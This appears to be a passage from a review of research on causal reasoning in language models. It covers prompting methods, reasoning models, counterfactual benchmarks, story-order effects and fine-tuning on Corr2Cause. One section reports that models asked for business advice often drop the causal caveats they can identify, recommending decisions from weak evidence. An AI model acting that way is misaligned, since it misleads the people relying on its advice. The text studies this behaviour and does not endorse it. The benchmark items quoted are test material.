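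| CausalCoT, majority of ten | 93.8 | 90.4 | 69.6 | 83.5 | 80.3 | 82.3 |
| CausalToT | 96.3 | 91.9 | 76.4 | 87.5 | 86.5 | 85.3 |
| CausalPoT | 91.6 | 94.4 | 92.5 | 92.5 | 90.3 | 89.6 |

Across all three kinds of story, the plain prompt scored 82.0%, the request to think step by step 83.2% and CausalCoT 79.6%. With 1,000 questions of each kind, a difference of one point could easily be due to chance. Taking the majority answer from ten attempts raised CausalCoT to 82.0%, the same as the plain prompt. Voting could not have raised the score much further, because all ten attempts agreed on about 40% of the questions.

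The plain prompt asked for a yes or no at the end of the response, so GPT-4o was free to calculate first. Shrestha and colleagues examined 100 of its wrong answers and attributed only 23 to using intuition instead of calculation. They attributed 42 to misreading the question and 27 to using the wrong formula. Step-by-step prompting cannot add much if the model already writes out its steps.

CausalCoT may even have made GPT-4o's answers worse by making it commit too early. In a sample of 50 failures, the first mistake was in classifying the query in 18 cases, in formalising it in 17, and in the graph in only 3. A model that chooses the wrong query type in step 2 will then derive and calculate the wrong quantity. CausalToT, which lets the model reconsider at these steps, scored 86.4% overall.

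CausalPoT scored highest, with 90.8% overall, and removed almost all of the gap between counterfactual questions and the rest. But software written by causal inference experts supplies much of the solution. GPT-4o still has to choose the right function and specify the problem correctly.

Small models can have trouble just completing the step-by-step format. Yu and Zhou tested a shorter, four-step version of CausalCoT on interventional questions with five open models of 3.8 to 14 billion parameters. Average accuracy fell from 62.6% with a direct question to 30.9%. But 48% of the responses contained no readable yes or no, and Yu and Zhou had limited responses to 256 tokens (words or parts of words), which leaves little room for four written steps. About 60% of the readable answers were correct, nearly the same as with the direct question. The drop is therefore better evidence of unfinished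 responses than of faulty causal reasoning. Yu and Zhou's own five-step prompt produced few unreadable responses, but it also lowered accuracy, to 57.2%.

The pattern also appears outside causal questions. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Science Report 2*, found that asking models without built-in reasoning to think step by step modestly improved their average performance but made their answers more variable. Reasoning models improved only marginally and took 20% to 80% longer to answer.

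### Reasoning that models learn in training

A reasoning model is trained, usually through reinforcement learning, to write long solutions, so it writes a chain of thought even when the prompt doesn't ask for one.

To measure the effect of built-in reasoning, Clarke and colleagues generated 9,866 questions with CLadder's program and tested three OpenAI models on them, with reasoning off and again with reasoning at a medium setting. The table shows accuracy in per cent, overall and for five of the ten question types.

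| Questions | GPT-5.2, off → on | GPT-5.5, off → on | GPT-5.6 Sol, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 76.3 → 91.7 | 81.4 → 94.7 | 84.4 → 93.5 |
| Correlation | 66.6 → 94.1 | 70.5 → 94.2 | 65.6 → 93.2 |
| Average treatment effect | 94.2 → 99.6 | 96.2 → 99.6 | 97.4 → 99.1 |
| Effect of treatment on the treated | 82.4 → 88.6 | 81.6 → 88.6 | 84.1 → 88.3 |
| Deterministic counterfactual | 62.2 → 88.9 | 70.1 → 94.0 | 72.2 → 93.4 |
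| Collider bias | 50.7 → 58.6 | 56.9 → 94.5 | 73.1 → 69.7 |

Built-in reasoning raised scores on correlation questions, such as the one about the alarm, by 24 to 28 points, much as CausalCoT raised scores on association questions in 2023. It raised scores on deterministic counterfactuals, such as the one about the candle, by 21 to 27 points. CausalCoT had added only 1.5 points to GPT-4's score on counterfactuals, but that figure also covers types that involve probabilities. Built-in reasoning added less on those types, between 4 and 17 points. Scores on average treatment effects had little room to improve, since all three models scored above 94% without reasoning.

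The results for collider bias are inconsistent across models. These questions ask whether one cause of an effect influences another cause of the same effect. For example, talent and effort both help students get into elite institutions, so the two are negatively correlated among admitted students, but talent does not affect effort. Reasoning raised GPT-5.5's score from near chance to 94.5% but left GPT-5.2's at 58.6%. GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell slightly, but this may be chance, because there were only 432 such questions and each score has a margin of error of about 4 points.

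Vamosi reports that three trained graduate students scored 94.8% on 100 CLadder questions, and GPT-5.5 matched that score with reasoning on. Clarke and colleagues themselves doubt that such scores reflect causal inference at all (see the discussion of patterns in the tests).

The comparison also does not show how much of the gain comes from training. Reasoning models are trained to work through a problem before answering, and they may answer immediately when reasoning is turned off. A third condition, with built-in reasoning off and a prompt that asks for written steps, would separate the benefit of writing out steps from the benefit of being trained to do so.

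Comparisons between papers cannot fill the gap, because the same model's score varies too much from one paper to another. GPT-4 scored 71.0% without any special prompt in Clarke and colleagues' test, slightly more than Jin and colleagues had measured with CausalCoT. GPT-4o scored 70.6% in Clarke and colleagues' test and 82.0% in Shrestha and colleagues' test. The papers used different model versions, question mixes and prompt wording, and together these differences shifted scores by about as much as the methods under study.

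Vamosi's results are some evidence that reasoning models do not depend on the six steps. Vamosi tested two open reasoning models, each with 32 billion parameters, using a version of CausalCoT. Qwen3 scored 84.2% on the whole of CLadder, and a small version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 78.0%. A smaller test used 500 sensible questions and a different prompt, taken from an earlier evaluation. Scores on counterfactual questions hardly changed, going from 71.5% to 72.4% for Qwen3 and from 67.9% to 67.6% for DeepSeek-R1. The only significant change was on associations, where Qwen3 fell from 93.8% to 89.2%. The two tests did not use the same set of questions, so this is a rough check.

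### CounterBench and the CoIn procedure

*CounterBench* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, AAAI 2026) tests only counterfactual questions. It has 1,200 yes/no questions with invented names and explicit rules, each involving five to nine events. Half of the answers are yes. The questions require no probability calculations and are difficult because the model must follow the rules through a long chain.

The questions come in five types. Basic questions change one event, and joint questions change two at once. Nested questions make a second supposition within the first. Conditional questions add an observation, and backdoor questions include a confounder. Two doctoral students who specialised in causal inference answered 200 of the questions in four hours, with an average accuracy of 97.75%.

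One question has these rules. Nuv causes Splee, Blen and Druk. Plog occurs if Druk does not, and Plog leads to Skrim. Either Skrim or Druk is enough for Zimb, which leads to Yurd, which leads to Wrox. If neither Nuv nor Splee occurred, would Wrox still occur? It would, because without Nuv there is no Druk, so Plog occurs and leads to Wrox through Skrim, Zimb and Yurd. A model with the standard prompt answered no, which is an easy mistake to make because Nuv is at the start of every chain.

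Chen and colleagues devised a procedure called CoIn (short for counterfactual inference), which extends Pearl's three steps to five phases:

1. Extraction. The model lists the rules and the facts that the question states.
2. Abduction. It works out what any observations imply about the rest of the case. This question reports no observations, so there is nothing to infer.
3. Intervention. It sets Nuv and Splee to "does not occur" and drops the rules that would otherwise determine them.
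4. Forward inference. It looks for an event whose causes are all known, works out whether that event occurs, adds the result to the known facts and repeats this until it reaches Wrox. Without Nuv there is no Druk, so Plog occurs. Plog brings about Skrim, then Zimb, Yurd and Wrox. The answer is yes.
5. Backtracking. It goes through the rules again and checks that every result agrees with them. A mismatch means that an earlier step was wrong.

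The model carries out the search by writing it out as text, without a separate program, following instructions and worked examples in the prompt. The fourth phase keeps the model from guessing about an event before establishing the causes, and from working on parts of the graph that it cannot yet resolve.

CoIn scored 89.9% with Gemini-1.5-flash, a Google model from 2024, compared with 68.0% for the standard prompt and 71.0% for CausalCoT. A solver method, in which the model passes the problem to causal inference software, scored 52.8%, though Chen and colleagues had to rebuild that software from a published description.

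| Model | Standard | CausalCoT | CoIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 turbo | 50.6% | 49.1% | 58.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50.4% | 59.8% | 79.9% |
| GPT-4o | 52.8% | 75.8% | 89.4% |
| Gemini-1.5-flash | 68.0% | 71.0% | 89.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 51.9% | 74.2% | 91.8% |

In Chen and colleagues' tests, CausalCoT raised scores on counterfactual questions by 23 points for GPT-4o and 22 for DeepSeek-V3, although they write that it brings no significant improvement on these questions.

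The low scores with the standard prompt may partly reflect when the model was allowed to explain. In the *CounterBench* preprint's examples for CLadder questions, this prompt tells the model to begin with "Yes" or "No" and explain afterwards, so the explanation cannot improve the answer. If the CounterBench questions carried the same instruction, part of the gains from CausalCoT and CoIn came from letting the model write before it answered. A plain request to think step by step would have been a useful comparison, as it was for Shrestha and colleagues.

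CoIn's advantage over CausalCoT does not have this problem, since both let the model write before answering. In a sample of CausalCoT's mistakes on CounterBench, 86% occurred while the model was following the rules, after it had set up the graph correctly. For CoIn the share was 46%, of a smaller number of mistakes. On CLadder, by contrast, GPT-4o mostly failed at classifying and formalising the query. CounterBench states its rules outright and leaves little to classify, so CoIn may do better because it gives the model a procedure for following the rules carefully.

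### How much of the gain comes from the prompt's author?

To benefit from a procedure, a model must be able to carry it out. With the same CoIn prompt, DeepSeek-V3 scored 91.8% and GPT-3.5 turbo 58.9%. The choice of procedure also matters, since Gemini-1.5-flash's scores with CausalCoT and CoIn differed by 19 points. People who already knew how to solve the questions chose these procedures.

The prompts contain knowledge about the tests as well as about causal inference. Step 2 of CausalCoT lists ten query types, which are the ten types of question in CLadder. The CausalPoT prompt includes one example program for each of the three levels. It also tells the model not to confuse the probability of X given Y with the probability of X and Y together, a mistake Shrestha and colleagues had often seen GPT-4o make. Someone who asks whether a medicine works doesn't supply a list of possible query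 types, and finding the right method is a large part of the problem.

The CoIn prompt also contains several worked examples in the same wording as the test questions, so it is unclear how much of its gain comes from the search and how much from the examples. Examples alone can have a large effect. When Yu and Zhou gave Qwen2.5-14B five solved CLadder questions, it scored 72.2% on questions with placeholder names, compared with 64.0% without examples on the same questions in their ordinary wording. For three smaller models, the examples lowered accuracy on the ordinary wording by 6 to 11 points.

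Chen and colleagues found that CoIn also works on questions it wasn't designed for. On CLadder's counterfactual questions, two Gemini models averaged 79.0% with CoIn, compared with 64.8% with CausalCoT and 64.2% with the standard prompt. These results do not show that the models would have found the procedure themselves.

Results with built-in reasoning are better evidence of what a model can do alone, because the prompt doesn't supply a method. On CLadder, GPT-5.5 with reasoning on scored higher than GPT-4o did with CausalPoT, although the two studies used different questions. But on CounterBench, Clarke and colleagues measured only about 50% for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, even with reasoning on. This is hard to reconcile with the higher scores that much older models reached on CounterBench with CoIn (see the discussion of patterns in the tests).

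Criticism from a second model can also improve answers, even when the critic is not given a causal method. Vamosi had Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 debate their answers. One model answered first, and the other looked for flaws. If they disagreed, they exchanged arguments for up to two more rounds. Accuracy on counterfactual questions rose from 71.5% to 80.4% when Qwen3 answered first, and from 67.9% to 80.0% when DeepSeek-R1 did. The critic's instructions did not mention graphs, adjustment or types of query. However, the model that answered first had received the steps of CausalCoT, so the experiment does not show what debate would achieve without them.

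## When does reasoning follow the familiar story instead of the stated facts?

Language models sometimes answer questions about a story based on what usually happens, even when the events in the story are different. Prompting a model to write out its steps corrects only some of these errors, and models trained to reason make fewer of them. On CLadder, CausalCoT helped GPT-4 about as much with counterintuitive stories as with sensible ones, but CLadder's questions state every causal relation and probability. In ordinary prose, a model must first infer what caused what, and knowledge of what usually happens can distort that inference.

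### Stories told in reverse order

Yamin, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Struggle to Balance Reasoning and World Knowledge in Causal Narrative Understanding*, tested whether the order in which a story presents events affects a model's answers about what caused what. They had a language model invent everyday events, linked these into causal chains of 4 to 20 events, and had the model write one sentence for each link. A forward story mentions each cause before its effect, while a reverse story starts with the last link and works back. For the chain art exhibition → wine tasting → charity fundraiser, the reverse story opens with a fundraiser made possible by a successful wine tasting, then explains that the tasting happened because of the exhibition. The researchers gave the model under test a story and asked whether one event caused another, directly or indirectly.

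GPT-4o did very well on forward stories and much worse on reverse ones, where it often took the earlier-mentioned event to be the cause. Its accuracy on reverse stories also fell as the chains got longer. Asking it to reason step by step made little difference, and so did giving it four worked examples, although one of them was a reverse story. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two Llama 3.1 models showed the same gap between forward and reverse stories.

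The researchers also asked the model to arrange all the events of a story in causal order, then used a program to read the answers off the resulting chain. On reverse stories, this method was about 50% more accurate than the other prompts, and as accurate as it was on forward stories. But the improvement disappeared when the researchers gave the model its own chain along with the story and asked the question again.

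Yamin and colleagues measured how often GPT-4o's direct answers agreed with its own causal chain, and on reverse stories the two often differed. GPT-4o's answers were therefore often causally inconsistent, because no causal model fits both a chain in which one event leads to another and a denial that the first event caused the second.

### Stories that contradict common knowledge

In a second experiment, all the stories told events in the order they happened, but some had unlikely plots. In one, a stressful job makes a woman lose sleep, the lack of sleep makes her unusually cheerful, and her cheerfulness sharpens her thinking. In this story the stressful job led to increased happiness, though most people would expect the opposite. GPT-4o usually answered correctly when a story matched common knowledge and usually failed when it did not. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did far worse on the unlikely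 stories than the Llama models, possibly because the first two had learned more about the world from more training text.

Yamin and colleagues repeated the test with chains from CauseNet, a database of causal claims collected from the web. A language model wrote the sentences for some stories, and the researchers used sentences from the web for others. To find conflicts with background knowledge, they asked the model whether one event typically affects another and whether such an effect would be unusual. About 5% of the relations conflicted with the model's answers. One example was a chain leading from stream-bank erosion to higher prices. The researchers then compared 100 stories with such a conflict to 100 without one. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

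| Model and source of the sentences | Conflict | Direct question | Step by step | Extracted chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, model-written | no | 99.8 | 99.6 | 99.9 |
| GPT-4o, model-written | yes | 67.2 | 73.1 | 98.7 |
| GPT-4o, web | no | 90.9 | 89.2 | 97.9 |
| GPT-4o, web | yes | 52.1 | 57.6 | 93.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, model-written | no | 88.4 | 83.7 | 99.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, model-written | yes | 61.4 | 57.9 | 98.2 |
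| Llama 3.1 8B, web | no | 81.6 | 79.2 | 95.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, web | yes | 48.8 | 49.9 | 93.2 |

Step-by-step prompting raised GPT-4o's score on the conflicting stories by about 6 points, but that score was still 26 to 32 points lower than its score on the other stories. The prompting did not reliably help Llama.

The high scores for the extracted chain should be discounted somewhat because the prompt supplies part of the answer. It instructs the model to put every event into a single chain, where each event causes all the later ones, so the model only has to find the order. A direct question doesn't include this information. When Yamin and colleagues used stories with branching causes, extracting the graph did not significantly improve results.

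Some of the causal links in the web stories are also disputable. One chain runs from bankruptcy to bad credit to rejection to anger, but the sentence about rejection concerns a loan application, while the sentence about anger describes a bully who resents rejection. A careful reader could easily put the four events in the intended order and still deny that the bankruptcy caused the bully's anger. Graduate students reconstructed at least 97% of the chains exactly, but the models also do well at this ordering task, and nobody measured how people answer the direct questions. Disputable links cannot explain the whole drop, though, since GPT-4o also lost more than 30 points on the model-written stories, which are more coherent.

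Yamin and colleagues tested the reasoning model GPT-5 Thinking only on the invented stories. It closed the gap between forward and reverse order and did much better on the unlikely plots. As on CLadder, reasoning learned in training helped more than asking the model to write out its steps.

### When is background knowledge the right guide?

The story is enough to establish whether the job made this woman happier, but it is at best weak evidence that stressful jobs make people happier in general. Suppose a reader gives the general claim a 5% chance of being true, and would be six times as likely to come across such a story if the claim were true as if it were false. Reading the story then raises the odds from 5:95 to 30:95, a probability of 24%, so the reader should still answer no to the general question.

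Relying on background knowledge is therefore an error only if the question stipulates its own facts. To find out whether a language model makes this distinction, one can ask both questions about the same story:

| Type of model | "In this story, did the job make her happier?" | "Do stressful jobs generally make people happier?" |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps story and world apart | yes | no |
| Always uses background knowledge | no | no |
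| Believes whatever it reads | yes | yes |

Both questions are needed because the first alone would not detect a model that accepts every claim, and the second would not detect one that ignores the story. Another version of the story, in which the job makes the woman lose sleep but something unrelated cheers her up, would detect a model that answers yes to any question about a story.

The CauseNet experiment comes close to this test. For the conflicting pairs, the researchers chose only relations that GPT-4o had denied when asked about them in general. Asked about the same relations "according to the hypothetical narrative", it gave the story's answer 67% of the time for model-written stories and 52% for web stories. That wording leaves little doubt that the question is about the story, so a misunderstanding is unlikely to explain the errors. The prompt in the experiment with invented plots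 is easier to misread, because it gave the story "as context" and asked "Did A cause B?" The researchers asked the general question without showing the story, so they could not tell whether reading it would have changed the model's general answer.

Many what-if questions require a model to accept a false premise, such as that smartphones never caught on, while using what it knows about everything else. *Better Think Thrice* attributes this difficulty to training text, which mostly covers the factual case. In *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) asked six recent models 220 such questions from science, history and society. GPT-5.4 converted each answer into a graph of causal claims and graded it. The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 64.6 out of 100.

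Among answers that scored below 60, 14.5% of GPT-5.5's and 30% to 39% of the other models' drifted from the premise back to the real world. Missing or unsupported causal steps were more common, affecting 49% to 70% of these weak answers, depending on the model. The comparison between models is less certain because the grader came from the same company as the highest-scoring model.

### Forty real policies

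Surprising real-world findings test background knowledge differently, because the general expectation is wrong but the study that refutes it may be in the model's training data. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (He, 2026) collected 40 published findings about the effects of policies and sorted them by whether an informed layperson would expect them. Thirteen were obvious, 6 ambiguous and 21 counter-intuitive. In one well-known counter-intuitive finding, Israeli daycare centres began fining parents who collected their children late, and lateness increased.

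Fourteen of the cases were yes/no questions. In the other 26, the model had to say whether an outcome would have increased, decreased or not changed significantly if the policy had not existed. He tested GPT-5.2, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 on each case with five prompts, ten times each, or 8,000 trials in all. The table shows accuracy in per cent on the 26 questions about direction.

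| Prompt | All 26 cases | The 8 counter-intuitive cases |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 72.0 | 70.0 |
| "You are an experienced econometrician" | 53.3 | 64.7 |
| Step by step | 93.1 | 83.8 |
| Structured list of mechanisms and confounders | 94.0 | 85.0 |
| Suggestion that the policy had no effect | 34.2 | 41.6 |

Step-by-step prompting raised accuracy by 26.7 points on the obvious cases, to above 95%, and by 13.8 points on the counter-intuitive ones, to 84%. The published averages imply that both groups started at about 70%, so different starting accuracies do not explain the difference in gains.

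He also fitted a regression that allows for some cases being harder than others. In it, step-by-step prompting multiplied the odds of a correct answer (the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong) by 17.3 on obvious cases. On counter-intuitive cases, the multiplier was 0.278 times as large (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.56), or about 4.8. A 50% chance of being right would therefore rise to 95% on obvious cases and 83% on counter-intuitive ones. The regression includes the yes/no questions, which the models got right 98.7% of the time whatever the prompt. The correct answer to all of these was no, so they provide little evidence about reasoning.

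In He's interpretation, the first written step starts from the intuitive belief, and later steps only partly overcome it. Taking a majority vote over ten attempts raised accuracy on the counter-intuitive cases only from 69% to 71.9%, so the models were repeating the same mistakes rather than guessing.

The questions ask what would have happened without the policy, which suggests another explanation. Fines increased lateness, so the correct answer is that lateness would have decreased without them. A model that wrongly treats fines as reducing lateness should answer "increase". But if it also ignores the removal of the policy, it will answer "decrease", because the two errors cancel out. Reasoning step by step could correct the second error but not the first, turning a right answer into a wrong one. In an obvious case, such as California's anti-smoking programme, correcting the second error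 turns a wrong answer into a right one.

This alone could make step-by-step prompting more useful for obvious findings. It would also explain why the models got only about 70% of these findings right with the plain question. He did not ask the models what each policy did, which would have shown whether they were wrong about the policy or lost track of the direction.

The evidence on counter-intuitive cases is also narrow. Accuracy was 39% on the daycare fines and 38% on American laws allowing people to carry concealed handguns, and these two of the eight cases account for about half of all the errors. Economists still debate the effect of the handgun laws. One researcher sorted the cases alone, and three annotators who tried to predict the findings agreed only modestly.

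Accuracy on the eight counter-intuitive cases ranged from 43.2% for GPT-4.1 to 94.5% for GPT-5.2, with Claude Opus 4.6 at 64.8% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 73.5%. Accuracy did not vary significantly with how often a study had been cited, which He takes as evidence that the models know the findings but fail to use them. But citation counts are only a rough guide to what a model has learned, and 40 cases is a small sample for detecting a relationship.

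### Retrieving causal knowledge or inferring it

Before these experiments, researchers already suspected that models mostly recall causal facts. *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2025; first presented in 2024) distinguishes two levels of causal reasoning, which are unrelated to Pearl's three. At level 1, a model retrieves causal knowledge from its memory or the text it is given. At level 2, it deduces causal relations, including new ones. The paper argues that the models of the time had reached only level 1.

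To test this, they built CausalProbe-2024, a set of multiple-choice questions about causes and effects in BBC and Guardian articles. The articles appeared between January and April 2024, after the four tested models' training data ended. GPT-3.5 wrote most of the questions, and each came with a short background text. A harder version added false cause-effect pairs as wrong options. The table compares two of the models on these questions and on older tests. Each cell gives the percentage of correct answers, first with a direct question and then with step-by-step prompting.

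| Test | Origin of the text | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | before 2011 | 94.8 → 95.1 | 99.1 → 99.1 |
| e-CARE | before 2020 | 81.4 → 80.2 | 86.1 → 86.4 |
| CausalNet | written by ChatGPT | 89.7 → 87.4 | 93.3 → 91.0 |
| CausalProbe, easy | news from 2024 | 73.2 → 73.7 | 75.8 → 75.3 |
| CausalProbe, hard | news from 2024 | 67.1 → 66.7 | 69.2 → 70.1 |

Writing out reasoning steps changed almost nothing. Chi and colleagues attribute the low scores on CausalProbe to its newer text and write that performance falls steadily as the text gets newer. But three of the four models did better on CausalNet than on the older e-CARE, which does not quite fit that pattern. The tests also differ in difficulty. Misleading options make questions harder whether or not a model has seen the topic, and GPT-3.5 may have marked some wrong answers as correct. A fairer comparison would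 use the same process to write questions from old and new articles.

Chi and colleagues also make a theoretical argument that language models learn to predict each word from the words before it, but word order is a poor guide to causation because a sentence can mention an effect before its cause. The errors on reverse stories are what we would expect if they are right. But GPT-5 Thinking also generates text one piece at a time and closed that gap, so generating text this way does not make the errors unavoidable.

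One way to rule out retrieval is to remove anything the model could have memorised. Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, did this with more than 20 language models. The models estimated probabilities in a simple graph where two independent causes share an effect, for example how likely one cause was given the effect and the other cause. The original prompts were about the economy, society or the weather. The abstract version replaced the variable names with random strings such as "u8jzPde0Ig".

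The graph constrains the pattern of answers, but no single number is correct because the prompts do not specify how strong the causes are. When the effect has occurred, evidence for one cause should make the other less likely, as with talent and effort among admitted students. Evidence for one cause should not change the probability of the other when nothing is known about the effect. Most models followed both rules more closely than 48 students had in an earlier experiment with the familiar stories. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers hardly changed when random strings replaced the names or when the prompt contained irrelevant text. Many other models' answers became steadier when they reasoned step by step.

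These results count against the claim that language models can only retrieve, at least for a small graph that the prompt describes in full. They are consistent with the errors on unlikely stories, since a random string cannot contradict anything the model learned in training.

Dettki and colleagues also found that people left more room for causes the prompt had not mentioned. They summarised each set of answers with this formula:

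P(E = 1 | C₁, C₂) = 1 − (1 − b)(1 − m₁)^C₁ (1 − m₂)^C₂

C₁ and C₂ are 1 if the cause is present and 0 if not, m₁ and m₂ are the strengths of the causes, and b is the chance that the effect occurs without either cause. If b = 0 and m₁ = 0.8, the effect is 80% likely with the first cause alone and never occurs without a cause. Raising b to 0.3 changes these probabilities to 86% and 30%. Most models answered as if b were close to 0 and the causes nearly always worked, while the students allowed for other influences and for causes that fail. The students' assumption is better if the question is about a real economy, but the models' is better if it is a puzzle meant to be complete, and the prompts did not specify which was intended.

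*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that people's answers about everyday causes also shift with the context and with small details that should not matter. So people and models whose answers shift in this way may still have some ability to reason.

### When a request for advice suppresses caution

Sometimes the stated facts do not support any causal conclusion, and the model relies on the familiar story instead. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, gave four models six business scenarios of this kind. In one, a company's staff needed an average of 40% less time to write reports after the company introduced AI, but other improvements to the workflow could explain the change. One version of each scenario asked the model to examine the data academically from the perspective of causal relationships, and the other asked for advice on a management decision.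 Okumura counted a response as cautious if it named a specific problem, such as a confounder or reverse causation.

| Model | Academic request | Request for advice | Advice after a prompt to reconsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 16.7% | 93.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 18.3% | 98.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 16.7% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.7% | 6.7% | 73.3% |

The last column comes from a second run, in which the models gave their advice and then received a one-sentence prompt to reconsider the judgment in terms of causal relationships. The prompt did not mention confounders or any other specific problem. Depending on the model, between 71.4% and 100% of the responses that had lacked caution then showed it. The models could evidently identify the problem but had not mentioned it until prompted.

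Nearly all the cautious advice came from the report-writing scenario, where the user asked how to judge whether the company should adopt AI. Three of the models were cautious in all ten answers to it. In the other five scenarios, the user wanted a recommendation or arguments for a decision, and only 1 of 200 responses was cautious. Okumura noticed this difference after seeing the results. Only one scenario asked an open question, so Okumura cannot separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the scenario.

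The academic request and the prompt to reconsider both mention causal relationships, which is almost an instruction to do what earns a high score. The high scores in those columns therefore show what the models can do when prompted to consider causation. The answers to the open question show that they can also do it without that hint. All the prompts were in Japanese, and the scenarios all concerned AI in the workplace. Claude Opus 4.7, one of the tested models, scored the responses, although its scores matched Okumura's in 90% of a sample of 50.

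An accuracy test with explicit requests for causal analysis would miss this behaviour, and so would a narrow consistency test that checks only for contradictions. A model can call the evidence inconclusive in one conversation and recommend the policy in another without contradicting itself, because the policy may in fact work. But when it recommends the policy, the model treats an association as the effect of an intervention only because the story is plausible.

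## Does supervised fine-tuning teach causal structure or the training format?

Fine-tuning on causal questions can raise a language model's accuracy from near chance to above 90% on new questions of the same kind. Researchers test what such a model has learned by rewording the questions, renaming the variables, or asking about causal relations missing from the training examples. The gains usually shrink on these tests, and some disappear.

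### How Corr2Cause turns correlations into causal questions

Zhijing Jin led the work on both Corr2Cause and CLadder, which date from 2023. CLadder questions provide a causal graph and ask for a calculation, while Corr2Cause questions list which variables correlate and ask whether a claim about the graph follows. Corr2Cause uses letters as variables, so a model can't rely on a familiar story to answer.

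Suppose A and B each correlate with C but are independent of each other. Does it follow that A directly causes C? Jin, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?*, built their questions around the Peter-Clark (PC) algorithm, a standard procedure for inferring causes from correlations. It works as follows:

1. Draw a line between every two variables, then erase the line between any two that are independent, either outright or once one holds other variables fixed. This leaves A – C – B.
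2. Look for colliders. A and B have no line between them but both connect to C, and they were independent without anyone holding C fixed. Both arrows must therefore point into C, which gives A → C ← B.
3. Give a direction to any remaining line that can point only one way without creating a loop or a new collider. Here none remain.
4. Check whether the claim holds in every graph that still fits. It does, so the claim is valid.

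Now suppose all three variables correlate, but A and B become independent once C is fixed. The lines are again A – C – B, but C is not a collider. Three graphs fit: A → C → B, A ← C ← B and A ← C → B. The claim that A directly causes C holds only in the first, so the correct answer is "invalid", even though the claim may be true.

Jin and colleagues generated all 6,325 graphs with two to six variables and grouped them into 2,376 classes whose members imply the same correlations. For each pair of variables, they generated six claims: that one variable is a direct cause, an indirect cause, a direct effect or an indirect effect of the other, that the two share a cause, and that they share an effect. The claim is valid in 18.6% of the resulting 207,972 questions.

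Because most claims are invalid, a model that always answers "invalid" is right about 85% of the time on the test set. Jin and colleagues therefore report the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of accepted claims that are valid, and recall is the share of valid claims that the model accepts. A model that rejects every claim scores 0, and one that accepts every claim scores 26.4, since its recall is 100% and its precision about 15%. Before fine-tuning, the best of the seventeen models tested did not do much better than accepting every claim. It was BART MNLI, a small model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and it scored 33.38. GPT-4 scored 29.08.

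### High scores that depended on the wording

Fine-tuning changed these results greatly. Jin and colleagues trained seventeen models on about 206,000 questions, then tested them on held-out questions and on two altered versions of the test. One version paraphrased the claim, and the other reversed the alphabet in the variable names, so that A, B and C became Z, Y and X. Neither change affects the correct answer. The table gives F1 scores for four of the models.

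| Model | Original test | Claim paraphrased | Letters reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large MNLI | 94.74 | 55.45 | 67.87 |
| GPT2-Large | 94.29 | 55.95 | 31.99 |
| LLaMA-7B | 91.98 | 56.41 | 53.92 |
| GPT-3 Davinci | 85.52 | 65.01 | 46.96 |

Someone who applied the PC algorithm would get the same score in all three columns. The fine-tuned models' scores varied, but most stayed well above 26.4, the score of a model that accepts everything, so training had taught them something that still worked after the changes. GPT2-Large scored close to that baseline when the letters were reversed.

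RoBERTa-Large MNLI, the best model on the original test, had its largest drops on indirect relations when the letters were reversed. Its score on indirect effects fell from 96.55 to 29.41. It accepted only 18% of the valid claims of this type, although 83% of the claims it accepted were valid. Its score stayed above 70 on all relations except indirect effects and indirect causes.

Jin and colleagues chose these two changes after analysing accidental correlations in their data, some of which could come from how the graphs were generated. The program draws arrows only from earlier variables to later ones. If the letters follow the same order, the cause in every valid causal claim comes before its effect in the alphabet. A model could then reject "D directly causes A" without reading the stated correlations, but if the alphabet were reversed, this shortcut would lead it to reject valid claims.

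The test set also reuses the training premises. The six-variable graphs form 2,207 classes with 90 questions each, or 198,630 questions in total. Jin and colleagues held out only 996 of these at random, so nearly every set of correlations in the six-variable test questions must also appear in training with other claims. A model could remember what is true of each set instead of working it out. *Structured Thinking Matters* (2025) likewise concludes that the fine-tuned models had probably memorised superficial cues.

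Renaming variables also affects models without this training. When Yu and Zhou replaced meaningful names with placeholders, accuracy fell in 39 of 40 combinations of model and test. But unlike replacing one letter with another, their change removes meaning that a model might use.

### Later results on Corr2Cause

The fine-tuned models of 2023 were small by later standards, and the best later scores come from models not fine-tuned for the task. In *Causal Reasoning in Pieces*, Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar (2025) gave reasoning models a prompt that lists the steps of the PC algorithm. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 66.28 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 64.57. When the researchers gave each of the four steps its own prompt and used a program to pass the results from one step to the next, the scores rose to 83.83 and 79.83. o3-mini made almost no mistakes in finding the lines and colliders. Its errors came mainly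 in the final step, checking the claim against every remaining graph.

Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar did not repeat the renaming and paraphrasing tests. In *Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation*, Sgouritsa, Aglietti and colleagues (2024) ran both tests on a similar method, which breaks the PC algorithm into a sequence of smaller questions. The method improved the scores of five models, and the results held up under renaming and paraphrasing, though most scores were below 50. A model that follows a procedure should depend less on particular letters or phrases than one that learned to go straight from the text to a verdict.

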